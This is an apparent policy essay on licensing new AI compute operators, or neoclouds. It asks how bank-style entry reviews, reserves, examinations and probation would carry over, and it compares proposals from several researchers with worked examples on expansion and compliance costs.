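Private neoclouds can usually withhold detailed accounts until they sell shares to the public. Even investors who have studied Nscale's planned listing disagree widely about the company. Nscale wants a valuation of $30 billion, while one group of investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. Firmus's decision not to list probably means outsiders will learn less about its finances.

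Listed companies can also leave out customers' names. A customer that provided 15 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 appears in its annual report only as "Customer B". There may be ordinary commercial reasons for this, but someone looking for misuse would want to know who such a large customer is.

The chips are just as hard to count. CoreWeave reports megawatts, which give only a rough idea of how much computing its clusters can do, because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips but hasn't disclosed how many it owns or which models.

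The hardest thing to find out is what the machines are used for. Reuters had 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, far more than a lender or a journalist normally sees, and still couldn't tell who had used the computing power. A customer can rent capacity and pass it on to someone else, so the name on a contract may not be the user's, and the operator may not know who the user is unless it checks.

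## Whether the bank process fits compute operators

Several researchers and campaigners want governments to ask more of compute operators, partly because an operator may be the only company able to find out who is using its machines. None of them seems to have proposed putting new operators through the process for new banks, so this is an analysis of how that might work.

### What others have proposed

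The campaign group ControlAI comes closest to proposing a licence to open a cluster. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three licences, for training AI models, for running large amounts of computing power, and for building applications. Cloud providers and data centres would need the compute licence if their machines could perform more than 10^17 calculations a second, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. ControlAI doesn't explain how the regulator would judge an applicant with no track record, or whether it would watch new licensees more closely.

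The threshold is low enough that a university might reach it, with about 100 to 160 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common type from 2022. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports only from clusters a thousand times more powerful (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that hardware owners and AI developers could need different licences. In his example, Microsoft gets a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI then applies for permission to train a model in one of them. He doesn't describe a separate route for a new hardware owner, but he warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

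Other proposals concentrate on customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows the rules that make banks identify their clients. Compute providers would check who owns and runs any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and would report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim expect the work to fall on a few rich companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and make no special provision for new providers.

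That expectation looks less reliable now that there are hundreds of neoclouds. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* says neoclouds face lower barriers to entry than traditional cloud companies because they don't need to build a full range of cloud software. Unless the threshold is high, many of the firms checking customers will be young and small.

Heim and colleagues also suggest regulating the providers themselves through spot checks and possibly licences like those for operators of critical infrastructure. In the longer term, they think "prudential regulations" may be needed to ensure that providers are fit to enforce rules on a government's behalf. In banking, that term covers the rules that keep banks sound. However, they don't propose an entry review or a probation for new providers.

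The main worry is providers that develop AI themselves or have close ties to a developer, since both sides would gain from hiding a violation. US banking law has a comparable separation between banks and commercial companies, though *Reforming the Bank License* (Zaring, 2025) argues for rethinking the old rules. A strict separation in compute would be very disruptive, because Google, SpaceX and others run clusters both for themselves and for customers.

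In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments supervise AI developers much as they supervise banks. Officials could read internal documents, interview staff and use their own judgement about when to intervene. The law would forbid a developer to train a model above a certain size unless it accepted this supervision. A new developer would therefore come under supervision when it reached the threshold, but Wills doesn't describe a review of its business plan or a period of extra scrutiny.

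Wills also lists the drawbacks. Supervisors may defer to an industry that could offer them much higher salaries. They may also use their discretion arbitrarily, and hackers may target them for the secrets they hold. All of these would apply to supervisors of compute operators too.

Governments have begun to require customer checks. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries to identify the end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia.

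Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department more power to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate has not yet done so, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A milder bill described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. None of these measures would require a regulator to decide whether a new operator is fit to open.

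### The bank process, item by item

The main parts of the bank process would translate roughly as follows:

| Bank requirement | What a compute regulator would check | Main harm addressed | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Who will use the chips, where they will be and who is paying | Both | Mostly |
| Capital | Money for grid costs and an orderly closure | Financial | As a reserve, without the leverage ratio |
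| Management vetting | Who controls the firm and whether its security staff have relevant experience | Security | Yes |
| Pre-opening examination | Whether defences and customer checks work under test | Security | Yes |
| Consent for plan deviations | Large changes in size, sites or customers | Both | Yes, with a deadline for the answer |
| Early examinations | Chip counts, customer records and further break-in tests | Security | Yes, timed by growth |

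### Plan, capital and managers

A three-year financial forecast would probably be the least useful part of an operator's plan. CoreWeave's forecast in 2017, for example, would have been about cryptocurrency. A regulator would learn more by asking who will use the chips, whether the site has a firm grid connection, and where the money comes from.

Some of this information may become public anyway. A House bill from October 2026 would require data centre operators to disclose who owns them and how much energy and water they use, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). Companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. But the bill covers only disclosure, so officials couldn't use it to refuse an operator whose answers worried them.

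The plan could also set limits on customers, as a bank's plan sets limits on risk. Nvidia reportedly already refuses to sell to companies that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A regulator would need to limit the absolute amount as well, because a percentage alone would be a weak safeguard. An operator with 500 megawatts could rent 245 of them to Chinese firms and stay under 50 percent, though 245 megawatts is almost five times the entire capacity of a 50-megawatt operator.

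The leverage ratio works poorly for compute operators, partly because no one knows how fast AI chips lose their value. Suppose an operator buys $1 billion of chips and still owes $550 million on them after two years. If the chips last six years, they are worth about $667 million at that point and the owners have $117 million left. If they last four years, the chips are worth $500 million and the owners have nothing left. The operator could pass or fail a capital test depending on which lifetime its accountants chose.

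The ratio would also protect the wrong people. In banking it protects depositors and the insurance fund, but a neocloud's creditors are mainly professional lenders and large customers, who can protect themselves better than depositors can. Electricity customers have a stronger claim to protection, because they may have to pay for power lines that a utility built for a data centre that later closed.

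Congress has taken up that problem. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have states consider making data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, even if they cancel their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*. The House passed it by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The Senate has passed a different bill that would have the federal energy regulator set financial protections for data centres above 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*.

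A duty to pay is worth little if the company has no money. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines for a new operator, which agrees to repay it evenly over ten years but collapses after two. The operator still owes $160 million, and the utility has to wait with the other creditors to be paid. If the operator had put up a deposit or a guarantee from a sound bank, the utility could collect at once. This is Shavell's argument for making sure that firms can pay for the harm they cause.

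A second reserve, like the 180 days of expenses that trust banks must hold, could pay for an orderly closure. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a 50-megawatt cluster would cost about $15 million for 180 days. Staff and rent would add to this, but the total would still be small compared with the price of the chips. The reserve might also improve security a little, because an operator short of cash has more reason to accept a doubtful customer or put off a repair.

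Management vetting probably carries over better than any other check at the application stage. A regulator would ask whether the proposed security chief has protected a large data centre before, much as the OCC asks whether a bank's managers have run its type of business. Perhaps few people have protected a large AI cluster, so the regulator would probably have to accept experience at other kinds of data centre.

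The regulator would also need to find out who is really in charge. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers collect the names of a customer's directors, senior managers and beneficial owners, and a regulator could ask operators for the same list. They use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which includes anyone who exercises substantial control over a company as well as anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it. That would cover Alice Huang if she ran Megaspeed without a registered post. The company could still leave her off the list, so officials would have to interview staff. The regulator could at least refuse or close a firm for giving a false answer, without having to prove that chips went to China.

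### Examinations and consent

A pre-opening examination could reveal more about a cluster than about a bank, because an expert team can attack a cluster before any customer arrives. The team could try to steal a dummy AI model, for example, or rent chips under a false identity. Inspectors could also compare the chips in the building with the purchase records.

Smith explains why screening should happen early. If a cluster has serious weaknesses, a foreign government could steal an AI system trained there before the developer has released or fully tested it. A licence that applied only at release would come too late to prevent the theft.

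However, clusters don't have one clear opening day, because an operator may switch on one hall while builders are still working on the next. The pre-opening examination would then have to cover the shared security systems once and each new hall separately.

The rule on deviations from the plan would have to define a material change. If every new contract counted, the regulator would end up reviewing the company's routine sales. It could instead require consent for a new site, a doubling of capacity, or a new customer that takes more than a quarter of the chips. Egan and Heim suggest a similar check one level down, in which providers watch for customers whose use of computing power outgrows the project they described. An operator can detect that growth from its billing records, and the regulator can detect the operator's own growth from its capacity.

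Once an operator opened, examiners could check much of its business without reading its customers' files. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would compare allocation logs, billing records and usage figures to work out how much computing power each customer had received. Cloud providers would report the totals twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds inspections of the providers' customer-identity records and system settings.

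Twice a year may be too seldom for a fast-growing operator. At CoreWeave's pace from late 2025 to late 2026, active power would grow by about 70 percent between reports. Tying examinations to growth would avoid this problem, but a slow-growing operator would still need one every year or so because attackers' methods change too.

### Growing from 50 to 500 megawatts

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of probation affects a practical decision. A regulator approves an operator for 50 megawatts, the size above which, according to Broadband Breakfast, a House bill would require AI data centres to file annual environmental reports. After 18 months the operator wants to expand to 500 megawatts, a little less than CoreWeave had running in late 2025. It can add 25 megawatts a month, so it would finish in month 36 if it started immediately.

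If the hypothetical operator earned as much per megawatt as CoreWeave, each month's delay to the extra 450 megawatts would postpone more than $300 million in revenue. CoreWeave's results for the third quarter of 2026 imply revenue of about $700,000 a month per megawatt.

Suppose first that the regulator sets a fixed three-year term with regular examinations but no limit on size. The operator starts building immediately and reaches 500 megawatts in month 36, as its probation ends. By then, 90 percent of its capacity is less than 18 months old, and 45 percent is less than nine months old. The operator earned most of its clean record while running a much smaller cluster. The regulator could forbid any expansion during the term, but that would delay the operator by 18 months even if its security were excellent.

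Now suppose that the operator needs consent for each large expansion. It grows from 50 to 100 megawatts, then to 200, 400 and 500. It applies for each step when it starts building the one before. The delay depends on how quickly the regulator answers:

| Step (megawatts) | Building time | Wait if answers take 2 months | Wait if answers take 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
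| 100 to 200 | 4 months | None | 4 months |
| 200 to 400 | 8 months | None | 2 months |
| 400 to 500 | 4 months | None | None |
| **Total** | **18 months** | **2 months** | **12 months** |

The operator reaches 500 megawatts in month 38 if the regulator answers quickly and in month 48 if it answers slowly. The example assumes that the regulator starts each review before the previous step is finished. If the regulator insisted on seeing each step in operation first, it would have better evidence, but the operator would wait longer.

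The third possibility is to end the restrictions when the operator passes set tests. At 50, 100, 200 and 400 megawatts, an outside team tries to steal a dummy model and sign up as a false customer, and inspectors count the chips. The operator can't expand until it passes. If each round takes a month and building stops during the tests, the operator reaches 500 megawatts in month 40 and takes a final test there. A failed round adds however long the operator needs to fix the fault.

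The operator has some control over this timetable, unlike the timetable for consent. But it may prepare only for the tests it expects, as some new truckers may have done for their audits, so the examiners should vary the tests. Passing at 50 megawatts is also weak evidence of how the operator will manage ten times as many machines, so a single early test wouldn't be enough. The tests at 200 and 400 megawatts are more informative.

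The fixed term looks weakest for a firm like this one, because it ends on a set date regardless of what the firm is running. Consent and tests would work well together. The regulator could publish the standard for each size, promise an answer within 60 days of a complete application, and allow the expansion if the operator passed. It could also require a year without serious problems at the final size before lifting the restrictions, because a one-month test won't reveal faults that develop slowly.

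Future chips might enforce such limits automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would need a digital licence from an authority to perform certain tasks, such as very large training runs. The authority could issue the licence after an audit and let it expire if the operator broke the rules, which would be easier than going to court to close the operator. But if the chips needed a licence for all use, whoever controlled the licences could switch off the whole cluster, so the licensing system would be a target for attackers. Licensing also wouldn't help with chips that lack the feature.

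### Delay

Critics could fairly say that an AI regulator would never keep up with examples like this one. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in such an agency, and points out that the US government lacks expertise in machine learning. Late audits in the trucking programme show how an AI regulator could fall behind.

The best reply is that building a cluster takes time anyway, apparently about two years in CoreWeave's case. A regulator could review the plan during construction, as the OCC does with a bank that has preliminary approval, and require final consent only before the operator switches on the machines.

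This would remove most of the delay for a new site, but by the time of the final decision, the operator may have spent billions of dollars, and the regulator will be under heavy pressure to approve. Early approval with clear conditions would reduce the pressure somewhat, because the operator would know from the start what it had to show. The reply is also weaker when an operator puts new chips into an existing building, which can happen much faster.

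### Protection for established companies

A licence for new operators would raise costs for the firms that compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. McKinsey reports that these competitors, known as neoclouds, charge up to 85 percent less for AI chips than the largest cloud companies, so customers could pay much more if fewer neoclouds opened.

Heim and colleagues expect their own scheme to have only a limited effect on competition because it would cover only providers that can support very large AI workloads. That depends on the threshold. Suppose that complying costs any operator $5 million a year, and that each earns as much per megawatt as CoreWeave:

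| Size of operator (megawatts) | Annual revenue ($ million) | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 12% |
| 50 | 430 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 4,300 | 0.1% |

The cost could ruin the smallest operator but would hardly affect the largest. ControlAI's threshold would cover clusters far smaller than 5 megawatts, so it would probably harm competition much more than a 50-megawatt threshold.

A regulator could also hold established companies to the same security standards as new operators with clusters of the same size. New operators would then face more frequent examinations, but not a higher standard. Large companies would still have the advantage of a large legal department, but Amazon couldn't run a cluster with defences that the regulator would reject at a start-up.

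### Moving abroad

Customers can use a data centre on another continent. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, providers and customers may move to places with weaker rules, and the riskiest projects will have the most reason to leave. Rules aimed at new operators affect the firms that can leave most easily, because a new firm chooses its site before it builds, while an existing data centre can't move.

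The usual answer to operators moving abroad to avoid a licence is to control the chips. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which countries would get the most advanced chips only if they adopted similar oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a system of regulation. An operator that moved to a country outside the system would then have trouble getting those chips.

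The November 2026 rule shows that the US government is willing to use this power over foreign data centres. JPMorgan thinks the Remote Access Security Act could go further and lead US authorities to require customer checks and licences from Asian cloud providers, according to NDTV Profit. But these measures are mainly meant to keep chips from China and a few other countries. They wouldn't stop an operator from moving to a friendly country with lax security rules.

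Control over chips may also weaken. JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading AI developers has dropped from more than 80 percent to 39 percent, as developers turn to their own chips and other suppliers. A government could still control chips from other American companies, but it couldn't rely on one supplier to refuse bad customers. Heim and colleagues add that the club approach could hurt the US chip industry and works only while the United States and its partners keep their lead.

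### What operators can see

The customer checks depend on an operator being able to tell what its customers are doing, and often it can't. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can usually work out how much computing power a customer has used, and probably whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. Without access to the customer's code and files, it can't currently see which data went into the training or which safety tests the developer ran. Egan and Heim note that some providers sell services designed to make such access technically impossible.

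An operator could therefore pass every examination and still rent chips to someone building a dangerous system. A customer can also split its work among several providers. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 calculations, the size that Biden's order required developers to report, would take about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If the customer rented that many from three providers in turn, for 30 days each, no provider would record more than a third of the total.

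Each provider would still know that one customer had rented 60,000 chips, which few customers do. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the rate of use as well as the total. Providers could also share information, though Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict this. Customers could evade the rate check by renting fewer chips for longer or using false names, but this would slow them down and create more records.

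A regulator should hold operators responsible only for what they can reasonably find out. Banks, like compute operators, often don't know what a customer will do, so their duties are limited to checking identities and reporting suspicious patterns. These duties work only if someone enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

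Heim and colleagues also hope for a technical solution. Some chips can keep a customer's data secret while proving certain facts about the work, such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test. When they wrote in 2024, these methods still needed validation in commercial use. Until the methods work reliably, a compute licence is better suited to preventing theft and catching false customers than to judging what customers who appear honest are building.

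### New firms or large ones?

The bank process singles out firms because they are new, which may be the wrong way to decide which compute operators need extra scrutiny. New banks and trucking companies have worse records than established ones, but there is no comparable evidence that new operators run less secure clusters. Older companies can also grow quickly, as CoreWeave did when it nearly tripled its active power in a year at about nine years old. They can also be new to the business, as SpaceX was when it began renting out computing power.

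Some proposals would apply the same rules to firms of any age. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow AI chips only in monitored and secure facilities. Owners of existing data centres that hold the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips would have to refit the sites or move the chips elsewhere. This is far stricter than a bank-style licence, but it would cover a large cluster even if its owner was well established.

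Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* for regulating large AI developers instead. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They think only a handful of companies would qualify. Start-ups would avoid the cost of compliance, and the government could focus its few experts on the firms most likely to develop dangerous systems.

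One argument for regulating companies instead of models is that rules based on a model's size soon go out of date. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for example, could beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the limit in a 2024 California bill. Another argument is that some dangers come from a company's habits, such as hiring staff without proper checks, and have little to do with any particular model.

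Ball and Ramakrishnan also draw on banking. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, while a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. If AI is more like banking in this respect, as they think, a large operator needs continuing supervision, so ending most of the scrutiny after probation would be a mistake.

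Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their plan. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because so few firms are this large. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to smaller developers. They concede that their rule might not be enough in that case, and say they have no very good answer for the firms it would miss.

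Their rule would also miss most neoclouds, because a company can spend billions on chips and rent them all out without doing any AI research of its own. A regulator could reach some neoclouds indirectly by requiring large developers to use only clusters that met a security standard. This would protect the developers' models, but it would do nothing about an operator with unknown or dishonest customers.

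Applying the same idea to chip purchases would fill part of the gap. The law could require approval for any company, new or established, that spends or plans to spend at least $1 billion a year on AI chips. This would cover Amazon and Microsoft, as well as a start-up with enough backing to become large quickly. Megaspeed would have needed approval before making its $2 billion commitment in 2024, so officials could have questioned its owners before most of the chips arrived.
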